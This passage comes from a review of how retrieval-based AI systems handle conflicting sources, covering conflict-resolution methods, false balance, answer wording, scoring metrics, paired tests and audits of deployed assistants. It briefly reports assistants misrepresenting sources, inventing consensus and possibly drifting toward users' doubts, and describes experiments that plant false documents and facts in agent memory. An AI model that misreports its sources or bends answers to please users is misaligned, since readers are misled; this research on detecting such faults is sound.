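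In a single baseline run with the false documents, GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right. A general instruction to verify evidence raised this to 28, and an instruction to check summaries against records raised it to as many as 67. The second instruction had an advantage, because its writers knew what kind of false document to expect. The result still suggests that when a direct claim conflicts with a system's other evidence, it helps to search for the records behind the claim before deciding how to answer.

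Asking the user helps when they know something the pages don't contain. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born can say whether they mean the basketball player or the professor, but someone who asks when the Tarnbeck bridge opened can't settle the date. Models seldom ask or explain what they have assumed. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context. Only 27 of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, and 52% were wrong. When a question has only two or three possible meanings, answering each may be quicker than asking.

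### ConflictRAG

*ConflictRAG*, from May 2026, describes a system that chooses how to respond by the type of conflict. It works in five steps:

1. Retrieve. The system finds five documents, which make ten pairs.
2. Detect. A small classifier compares the embeddings of each pair. If its confidence is below 0.7, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges the pair instead.
3. Classify. The system labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion.
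4. Resolve. For a temporal conflict, it prefers the newest document and mentions the change. For opinions, it presents every view with its source. For a factual conflict, it scores the documents and favours the most credible.
5. Write. The model answers, notes the conflict, names its sources and adds a statement of confidence.

On 500 questions, most of them with planted conflicts, the system answered 71.4% correctly, against 65.3% for a single prompt that asked the model to find and resolve conflicts. When the researchers made the system treat every conflict as factual, its accuracy fell to 63.5%, which is good evidence for choosing the response by type of conflict. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers estimate that the answers' format accounts for up to 2.5 points of the score.

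For factual conflicts, however, the system favours one source even when the evidence is almost even, as with two documents whose credibility scores are 0.51 and 0.49. EvidentialRAG, which Hossain and colleagues built, instead chooses by the amount of uncertainty and ignores the type of conflict. A system could combine the two approaches by using the type of conflict to decide whether the cost rule applies, and then using $P$ to decide the form of the answer.

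The credibility scores have a deeper problem. GPT-4o-mini rates each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The system then weights each criterion by how much the documents differ on it. If $x_{ij}$ is document $i$'s score on criterion $j$ and there are $m$ documents, the calculation is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}}{\sum_i x_{ij}},\qquad E_j=-\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_i p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},\qquad w_j=\frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k(1-E_k)}$$

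The entropy $E_j$ is 1 when all the documents score the same on a criterion, so that criterion gets a weight $w_j$ of zero. The more the scores differ, the greater the weight. The system then compares each document with an imaginary best document, which has the highest score on every criterion, and an imaginary worst one, which has the lowest. If $D^+$ is the distance to the best and $D^-$ the distance to the worst, the credibility score is $D^-/(D^++D^-)$.

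If every document scores the same on a criterion, giving it no weight is harmless because it can't help choose between them. But scores on a criterion can vary widely and still have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose the record office's page on the Tarnbeck bridge scores 0.9 for authority and 0.1 for recency, while a new travel guide scores 0.6 and 0.9. If they score equally on everything else, recency gets about 95% of the weight and authority about 5%. The guide ranks first with a credibility score of 0.98, although a page's age is weak evidence of whether its opening year for the bridge is right.

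In the paper's tests, authority had the largest weight (0.312), followed by recency (0.245). The method chose the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual cases, compared with 78.3% when the model chose directly and 71.2% with equal weights. The weights suited those cases, but the formula that sets them never uses the correct answers, so they could be badly wrong for other questions. Setting the weights separately for each kind of question, using examples with known answers, would be safer. The consistency criterion can also favour a mistaken majority, as the paper acknowledges. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%.

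### MADAM-RAG and what came after it

An earlier system, MADAM-RAG, left the choice to a debate between AI agents. Wang and colleagues introduced it in April 2025 together with its test set, RAMDocs. Each agent reads one document and proposes an answer. An aggregator model summarises the proposals, and the agents can revise their answers after reading the summary. The debate lasts up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer.

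The 500 questions in RAMDocs average 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. For Michael Jordan's year of birth, the valid answers are 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and a false document gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

| Model | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 34.4% |
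| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Some of these low scores may come from how RAMDocs marks answers. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by replacing the right answer in a real text with a wrong one. If one page about the basketball player gives 1963 and another gives 1998, a model without outside knowledge may have no good reason to prefer either. Reporting both would then be the careful response, but RAMDocs marks it as wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that including misinformation can do more harm than leaving out a valid answer. That argument is reasonable when the system can tell which answer is false, but it is a weak reason to guess when the system can't.

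Later studies suggest that much of the benefit of such systems comes from simpler steps than debate. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, tested small models on questions with planted contradictions. Llama-3.1-8B got 13.9% right when it read the documents together. It got 50.6% when it answered from randomly chosen documents one at a time and took a vote, about the same as when three agents scored the documents first (50.2%). Qwen3-8B, which started at 60.8%, gained nothing from reading the documents separately. The study did not test MADAM-RAG itself.

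Selecting documents by relevance also helps. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) had models rate each document's relevance once and keep the best few. With room for three documents, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 16.4% to 19.2% on RAMDocs and from 56.1% to 63.7% on part of Cattan and colleagues' dataset. Adding assessors or repeating the ratings took two to three times as many assessment calls but gave no reliable further gain. For ten documents, rating each once takes 11 calls including the answer, and rating each three times takes 31.

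Kang and colleagues' version of MADAM-RAG, which replaces the debate with fixed rules, shows a trade-off between accuracy and caution. On naturally worded documents, it was right less often than a single prompt, but it gave an answer unsupported by any document in 5% of cases, compared with 19% for the single prompt.

### Whether systems should commit more often

One argument for committing more often is that caveats tire readers and hide usable answers. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a framework for understanding people's aversion to conflicting information, notes that contradictory messages from seemingly credible sources can confuse people and reduce trust. However, *First Impressions* (2026) found that when an AI summary disagreed with user reviews, the share of participants who felt they had enough information fell only modestly, from 89.3% to 80.6%.

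Badly placed hedges can do more damage. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces and asked whether they would accept its moves. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Adding precise descriptions and hedging only the wrong moves cut that to 36%, and people still accepted 74% of the correct ones. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The task had no conflicting documents, but a retrieval system with poor probabilities would misplace its hedges in the same way.

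Models' spontaneous hedges are also a weak guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so a reader who trusted an answer because it had no hedge would often be misled.

The main argument for committing less often is that readers can't see what a system has left out. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that people's trust in an answer did not always match its quality. Showing sources raised trust in answers to factual questions, but people largely ignored them when a question was subjective, which is when a missing view is hardest to notice.

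Readers check evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts, with two evidence documents available in the same window. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, compared with click rates of 10–28% for links in earlier studies. Written explanations of the AI's uncertainty did not change how often people relied on the AI, and some people found them confusing. These results favour exposing the sources over describing the system's uncertainty, though participants in an experiment are probably more diligent than someone doing a quick search.

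Committing too firmly can also backfire later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a randomised trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. At first, people who read an announcement that expressed certainty were no keener to be vaccinated than people who read one that expressed uncertainty. After both groups read conflicting information, vaccination intentions fell further in the first group. If the same holds for AI answers, a system that hides a conflict between its sources gains little and loses trust when the reader discovers the conflict elsewhere.

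The case for committing less is also strong when the recipient is another AI agent. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 122 false facts were planted in a memory shared by three debating agents. When the memory passed on only its top-ranked version of each disputed fact, the agents' final answers had an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct wording) of 0.116. When it passed on all the versions, with details of who wrote each one, the score was 0.456. Answers that repeated a planted falsehood fell from 22 to 7. That drop is too small to explain most of the gain in F1, so the agents probably also benefited from true facts that the memory had been discarding.

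An agent that gathers evidence for another agent should pass on any conflict it finds and leave the choice between resolving, hedging, exposing and declining to the last step, when the system has the most information about the reader and the stakes. If the system's probabilities are still unreliable at that point, exposing the conflict has an advantage over resolving or hedging it, because a reader who sees both claims and their sources does not have to rely on the system's estimate of $P$.

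## Writing the answer without false consensus or false balance

A system can choose the right form of answer and still misreport its sources in the wording. The examples below show five ways to write a false consensus, using invented claims about the Tarnbeck bridge.

| Fault | Faulty sentence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the minority | "Sources date the opening to 1931." | "Three popular sources give 1931, but the county record office gives 1934." |
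| Averaging figures | "Repairs would cost about £4 million." | "One engineer puts repairs at £2 million. Another puts them at £6 million, including new foundations." |
| "Experts agree" without a count | "Experts agree that the bridge is safe." | "Two of the three engineers who inspected the bridge called it safe. The third wanted a weight limit." |
| Citing a source for a claim it disputes | "The bridge opened in 1931 (newspaper, record office)." | "The newspaper gives 1931 and the record office gives 1934." |
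| Blending two accounts | "Ada Pell's bridge opened in 1934." | "The newspaper credits Ada Pell and gives 1931. The record office credits Tom Reeve and gives 1934." |

An unqualified answer of "1931" implies a false consensus if its wording or links suggest that all the sources support it. Giving the year alone doesn't, because that makes no claim about the sources.

Averaging is sometimes reasonable. If several people independently estimate the size of a crowd, their average may be the best figure available, and the answer can give it along with the range. But the two engineers priced different jobs, so the £4 million average is not the cost of either job.

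A careless check can miss the last two faults. The record office's page is about the bridge's opening, so a check that only compares topics will accept it as a citation for 1931. Each detail in the blended sentence has a source, but no single source gives both, so the system has to check the whole sentence against each page. If it deliberately combines facts from two pages, the answer should say so.

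Models seem to underrepresent minority views when they summarise opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their views differed from most people's. An automated judge then scored how well summaries by 18 models captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from self-described minorities scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps are small, and the judge agreed only moderately with human ratings. But an average can hide a few views that a summary left out completely.

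### When AI agents discuss the sources first

Some systems have several AI agents discuss the evidence before one of them writes the answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts get lost in such discussions. They broke 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements. GPT-5 marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then exchanged responses for three rounds.

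By the end, up to 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's response. Losses were worst with GPT-4.1 on news stories, while groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost between 22% and 38%. Discussion caused much of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical news facts when they all read one another's responses, but only 19% when they wrote three rounds without contact.

The agents' positions also converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, so the agents may have been returning to the model's usual answer instead of learning from one another.

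A fact counted as lost if the agents stopped repeating it, even though it was still in the transcript, and some of the loss is ordinary shortening. But GPT-5 rated the surviving facts as supporting a misleading account in 58% of news cases, up from 34% after the first round. Groups also gave the wrong verdict on 19% of moral cases that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly. That figure probably overstates the harm, because Wan and colleagues chose only cases the single model got right, so the groups could only match it or do worse.

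Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Using models from different companies helped somewhat, and 60% of critical news facts survived, compared with 36% for a mix of GPT models. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of evidence and caveats, though they did not test one. With such a record, the agent writing the answer could work from the original claims instead of the last round of discussion.

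### False balance in the news

Journalists faced the problem of false balance long before AI systems did. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 of the 3,543 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 that covered the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural changes alone explained it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised human causes, which was closest to the scientific consensus.

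They also classed 78% of 367 articles as balanced on what to do about global warming, but that figure is weaker evidence of bias. Whether to make emissions cuts compulsory depends on costs and values as well as science, so an article may be right to describe several positions.

Coverage has improved since then. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, 6% were falsely balanced and 4% denied or played down the human role. The comparison is rough because the newspapers differ and the later sample includes letters and editorials. McAllister and colleagues point out that people still cite the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem. An AI system could easily make the same mistake if its search returned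 only the older, more famous paper.

False balance still occurs in other subjects. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticises coverage of a September 2025 announcement for presenting the US President's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

A common remedy, which the BBC Trust and the US broadcaster NPR both recommend, is to tell the audience which side has most of the evidence. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works even when people see exact figures. In one experiment, 393 people each saw how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from an economist on each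 side.

The comments made people think the economists agreed less on the two issues where nearly all of them agreed. They also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the two issues that divided the economists, the comments made little difference to perceived agreement. Showing the percentages before the comments instead of after also made little difference.

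Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also read the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the two reviews distinguished less clearly between good and mediocre films. The effect was largest, at 0.59 standard deviations, when people had to rate the review excerpts first, and about half that size otherwise.

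An AI answer that reports "93% of economists agree" and then quotes one economist from each side may leave readers thinking the profession is split. A safer answer would briefly state what percentage disagree, and quote a dissenter only if the reader asks for the arguments.

Quoting more sources on the majority side may not make a misleading minority claim less persuasive. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Having five supporters of vaccination and one opponent, instead of three of each, did not reliably protect viewers against the opponent's claims. Warning viewers about false balance before the debate helped a little, and directly rebutting the opponent's claims helped more in the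 two experiments that tested both.

Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), stating the expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to the contrarians. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since such a statement can reduce the effect without removing it. These studies suggest that an answer should give the proportion and explain why the minority claim is weaker.

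Models might also drift into false balance to please a doubtful user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found little sign of this on climate change in three small, older open models. As users became more sceptical, Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. But on vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker. Cheon relied mainly on counts of certain phrases, which are a crude measure of how convincing a rebuttal is.

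### Three ways of setting the proportion

Wikipedia's due-weight rule gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or Wikipedia's editors. Editors should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. They usually leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles, so the article on the Earth does not discuss modern believers in a flat Earth. An AI system could likewise look at how reliable sources treat a claim and ignore how many web pages repeat it. The proportion still depends on the question, since someone who asks about flat-Earth beliefs needs an account of them.

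The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, separately rates agreement as low, medium or high, and uses both ratings to set a level of confidence. This distinction would help an AI system describe copied pages. If three sites repeat one newspaper's date, agreement among them is high but the evidence is limited. The IPCC also gives its probability words fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. An AI system that used such a scale could at least be consistent from one answer to the next.

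Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that some studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance if the effect is very large. The most useful habit for an AI system to borrow is giving a specific reason for each change. "The newspaper names no source for its date" is a reason a reader can check, unlike "the newspaper is less credible".

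GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the advice. An AI system needs to do the same when it firmly advises the lorry driver to plan for the lower clearance even though the higher figure is probably right.

### One answer at three lengths

A full report of a conflict has six parts:

1. What each side claims.
2. Who makes each claim.
3. How many independent sources each claim has.
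4. Why the sources may differ.
5. Which claim has better support, and on what ground.
6. What evidence would settle the question.

Suppose the system investigates the four Tarnbeck pages further. The travel guide and the enthusiast's website both took 1931 from the newspaper feature, which names no source. The record office's entry for 1934 describes a printed programme for an opening ceremony that year. That leaves one independent source for each date. If the newspaper has a reliability of 0.65 and the record office 0.9, and the two years start out equally likely, the probability of 1934 is about 83%. On the IPCC's scale, that is "likely" but not "very likely".

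A short answer could be:

> Probably 1934, although a local newspaper gives 1931.

With more room, the system could write:

> The bridge probably opened in 1934. The county record office has a programme for an opening ceremony that year. A local newspaper gives 1931, and two other websites repeat its date.

Someone preparing a heritage application would need the full version:

> The bridge probably opened in 1934. The county record office gives that date and has a printed programme for an opening ceremony that year. A local newspaper feature gives 1931 but names no source. A travel guide and an enthusiast's website also give 1931, but both took the date from the newspaper, so each year has one independent source. I think 1934 has better support because the programme was printed at the time. Both dates could be right if trains began using the bridge in 1931 and the ceremony came later. A railway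 timetable from 1932 should show whether trains were already crossing it.

All three versions contain the word "probably" and both dates. The shorter ones cut explanations first, because a reader who knows about the disagreement can ask for the reasons.

### What two AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models that cover uncertainty, sources and contested questions. This comparison uses the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude.

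| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express it when it should affect what the user does, normally in words instead of percentages | Show neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Sources | Treat instructions inside retrieved text as information, not as commands | Do the same, and judge reliability, for example by being sceptical of low-quality websites |
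| Contested questions | Describe significant views fairly, with attention in proportion to their support | Give balanced information where informed people disagree, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear |

Both documents reject false balance, but they differ more on authority. The Model Spec emphasises reliable sources, while the constitution asks Claude to follow evidence and sound reasoning even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic's approach could help when an official position is out of date. But a model may overrate its own reading of the evidence, so if it departs from an official position, it should at least report that position.

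The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The illustrative losses used earlier to choose a form of answer give the same order. But the ranking omits answers that report a disagreement without choosing a side. Neither document explains how to count independent sources, so a model could follow both and still count three copies of one claim as three independent confirmations.

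### Whether an AI answer is testimony

A speaker who passes on someone else's claim must report it accurately, including who made it and any known reason to doubt it. Asserting the claim directly carries more responsibility. An AI system that writes "The record office gives 1934" vouches only for having read the catalogue correctly, but if it writes "The bridge opened in 1934," it vouches for the date. Even when the system attributes a forum user's guess, the reader will reasonably assume that the guess is worth considering, so attribution alone doesn't justify repeating it.

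Philosophers disagree about whether an AI answer can be testimony. Marchal and colleagues note that some deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate in the way people do. On Richard Moran's account, testifying means assuring the hearer that a claim is true and taking responsibility for its truth. An AI system can write "I assure you", but it is hard to see how it could take responsibility if the claim turned out to be wrong.

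Jennifer Lackey's work supports a more permissive view. In one of her examples, a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution teaches it accurately because the job requires it, and the pupils still seem to gain knowledge from the lessons. If so, a speaker's statements need to be reliable, but the speaker doesn't need to believe them, and an AI system's statements could be reliable. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a middle position and call the output of machines "quasi-testimony".

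An AI answer is clearly testimony in the broad sense of a claim that someone accepts on a source's word. Moran's account still matters in practice, because if the system can't take responsibility for the date, the reader has more need to know who can, such as the archivist who catalogued the programme or the journalist who wrote the feature.

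## Testing whether a system handles conflict well

Ordinary factuality scores can't show whether an answer leaves out a conflict between sources. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits an answer into short claims and calculates the share that the reference documents support. It treats all the documents as one text, so a claim passes if any document supports it. The newspaper gives 1931 as the year the Tarnbeck bridge opened and the record office gives 1934, so an answer that states either year without mentioning the other gets full marks.

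### Scoring each claim against each document

*ConflictScore*, published in June 2026, keeps the documents separate. It works in three steps:

1. Split. A language model breaks the answer into claims.
2. Label. The model compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
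3. Calculate. A program turns the labels into two scores, and lower is better for both.

If claim $i$ has $s_i$ supporting documents and $c_i$ contradicting ones, and the answer has $n$ claims, the scores are

$$\text{CS-C}=\frac{\text{number of claims with } s_i>0 \text{ and } c_i>0}{n},\qquad \text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{c_i}{s_i+c_i}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. CS-R is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged across all claims. In the paper's worked example, each of an answer's six claims has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give the answer a perfect 1.0. But four of the claims also have a contradicting document, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. CS-R is 0.38, which includes the two undisputed claims as zeros. For the four disputed claims alone, the average is about 57%.

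Both scores have flaws. CS-C doesn't count a claim that every document contradicts, so a made-up year would score better than a disputed one. CS-R counts such a claim, but it depends on how many pages give each answer. With three Tarnbeck pages for 1931 and one for 1934, answering "1931" scores 0.25 and answering "1934" scores 0.75, even if two of the three 1931 pages were copied from the third. A tester should therefore group copies before calculating CS-R.

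The researchers tested the labelling step on ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents from five existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of its warnings were correct, for an F1 score of 0.94. It did worse on contentious questions whose documents agreed, though there were only 79 of these. Gemini wrongly reported a conflict on 16% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 29%.

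The team inspected 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors and blamed 28 on incorrect labels in the original datasets. Another 11 came from documents that contradict themselves, such as an article that cites experts who think cats can read human emotions but concludes there is no evidence that they can.

ConflictBench supplies the claims ready-made, so these results don't measure how well the splitting step works. That step may have affected the next experiment, in which three models wrote short reports from conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another instructed the model to be cautious and hedge, and the strictest instructed it to attribute information and point out disagreements. These are the CS-C scores.

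| Model | No mention of conflict | Asked to hedge | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance barely helped, and the strictest prompt made Qwen3-32B's score worse. The models may have ignored the instructions, but the researchers suggest the scoring could also be at fault. A model that follows the strictest prompt will write sentences like "The newspaper gives 1931, but the record office gives 1934." If the splitter keeps this sentence whole, both pages support part of it and it scores 0. If the splitter cuts it in two, each half may have one page for it and one against, so the balanced sentence scores as badly as a one-sided answer. Someone would have to read the reports to find out which explanation is right.

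The team also used the score to correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models give true answers. Each model read ten Google results and chose between two answers. It then received the conflicts ConflictScore had detected and chose again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, and three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. A prompt that just told the models to pay attention to the evidence produced gains between a quarter and two-thirds as large. Some of the difference may have come from the second attempt, which the models didn't get with that prompt.

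On questions where the method detected a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of 207 right ones to wrong. One of the right answers that became wrong was about chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling gum are illegal but chewing it is not. Several documents stated that chewing it was illegal too, and the model changed its answer to match them.

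### Checking what the answer leaves out

A system can get a perfect ConflictScore by leaving out everything in dispute. The answer "The Tarnbeck bridge carries a railway" scores 0 on both measures but is useless to someone who asked when the bridge opened.

A coverage check would catch this by starting from the documents instead of the answer. The tester lists the disputed points that matter to the question, then calculates the share of them that the answer reports as disputed. Suppose a user asks when the bridge opened and who designed it. The newspaper gives 1931 and Ada Pell, and the record office gives 1934 and Tom Reeve. If the splitter keeps contrasting sentences whole, the scores are as follows.

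| Answer | CS-C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada Pell's bridge opened in 1931." | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| "The bridge carries a railway." | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| "The newspaper gives 1931 and the record office gives 1934." | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| "The newspaper gives 1931 and credits Ada Pell. The record office gives 1934 and credits Tom Reeve." | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The list should include only disputes that a reader needs to know about. Otherwise, a system could raise its coverage by presenting a typing error as a rival view, which would be false balance. People therefore need to judge the sources when they build the test. The CONFLICTS dataset would be a good starting point because its annotators labelled the type of conflict behind each query.

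### Paired tests

These scores describe an answer but don't show what caused it. A paired test changes one thing about the documents and compares the answers before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it works even when nobody knows the right answer.

*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) applied this method to retrieval systems. Adding irrelevant text should leave the answer the same, changing a fact should change the answer to match, and adding a contradiction should make the answer acknowledge the conflict. Across five datasets and more than 28,000 altered versions, the systems broke these rules in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases. When checked against known correct answers, the method's verdicts had an F1 score between 0.927 and 1.000, while the best measure from RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for retrieval systems, reached only 0.570.

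Anyone with a few saved documents can run such a test:

1. Save the documents for a question, so that a new search can't change them.
2. Ask the question several times without any edit, to see how much the answer varies by itself.
3. Make one edit and ask again with the same prompt and settings.
4. Compare the year, the stated confidence and the sources that the answer names.

*RAG-Stress* (2026) recommends counting responses that give neither of the conflicting answers instead of discarding them. Discarding them would make a system that stops answering whenever its sources conflict look better than it is. The prompt also shouldn't reveal the purpose of the test. *CITECHOICE* (2026), which presents the same sources in different ways, uses an ordinary search-product prompt and doesn't tell the model that anyone is comparing documents.

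Here are five edits to a set of documents in which the newspaper gives 1931 and the record office gives 1934.

| Edit | Right response | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Add nine reprints of the newspaper's page | The year and confidence stay the same | The answer becomes more confident in 1931, cites "ten sources" or drops 1934 |
| Swap the two sources' names | The attributions change, and some confidence moves to the year now under the record office's name | The old attributions remain, or confidence ignores the names |
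| Reverse the order of the documents | Only the order of mention changes | The year, the confidence or the mention of a conflict changes |
| Remove the record office's page | The conflict disappears and confidence in 1931 rises | The answer still cites the missing page, or is the same as before |
| Add an impossible statistic to the newspaper's page | Trust in the page falls or stays the same | The page gains influence |

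A system also fails the copying test if the reprints make it less confident in 1931 than a single copy did, because it is then treating repetition as a sign of falsehood. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when given a note that three reports shared a source.

Swapping names works only if the text would be plausible from either source. A page that describes items in the office's own archive will look odd under the newspaper's name, and the model may react to the mismatch. If the two sources are equally reliable, swapping their names should not change the year the system reports or its confidence. The swap should also not affect how the system judges a claim it can fully check, such as a sum.

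Removing the dissenting page is probably the best test for false consensus. If the answer is identical with and without that page, the reader never learned about the conflict. The expected change is also easy to calculate. With one page of reliability 0.65 on each side and even starting odds, removing the record office's page should raise the probability of 1931 from 50% to 65%. A jump to near certainty would also be a fault.

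For the last test, the tester could add to the newspaper's page that "63.7% of the 40 local documents we examined support 1931." This can't be true because each document is 2.5% of the total, which makes 62.5% and 65% the nearest possible figures. The tester should also try a version with 65%. If both figures increase the page's influence equally, the system is responding to the presence of a statistic without checking it, as the models Pradhan and Goley tested largely did.

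A few questions are enough to detect a large effect. Suppose adding copies of a source changes a system's stated confidence on ten questions. If the changes were random, rises and falls would be equally likely, and nine or more rises would happen only about 1% of the time.

Each test is also worth running in two places, before and after the search. Kim, Pasini and Tonella altered some documents before the search and some passages after it. An edit made after the search is certain to reach the model, so any fault must come from the model. An edit made before the search also tests whether retrieval finds the altered page. The faults found in the two places overlapped by only 12% to 45%. Retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and reordering the passages together fixed 43.1% of the faults the team tried to repair.

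### Audits of deployed assistants

Large audits have examined the answers that ordinary users receive, but none measured conflict handling directly. For the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of fact from opinion.

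Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three systems each had them in fewer than 25%.

Assistants had particular trouble with questions whose facts were changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Georgia's public broadcaster complained that confident, polished answers contained "fabricated or assumed consensus".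 Assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which probably reduced the number of conflicting sources. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds about six months apart. The models tested, including ChatGPT's default, GPT-4o, are now old.

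The EBU said in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

A test in August 2026 had more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, when Russia had in fact shelled it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These questions test whether a system rejects false claims, so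 a system could do well on them and still handle disputes between credible sources badly.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing genuine disputes. It put 303 questions to nine search tools and research agents in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions, often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one statement on each side. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

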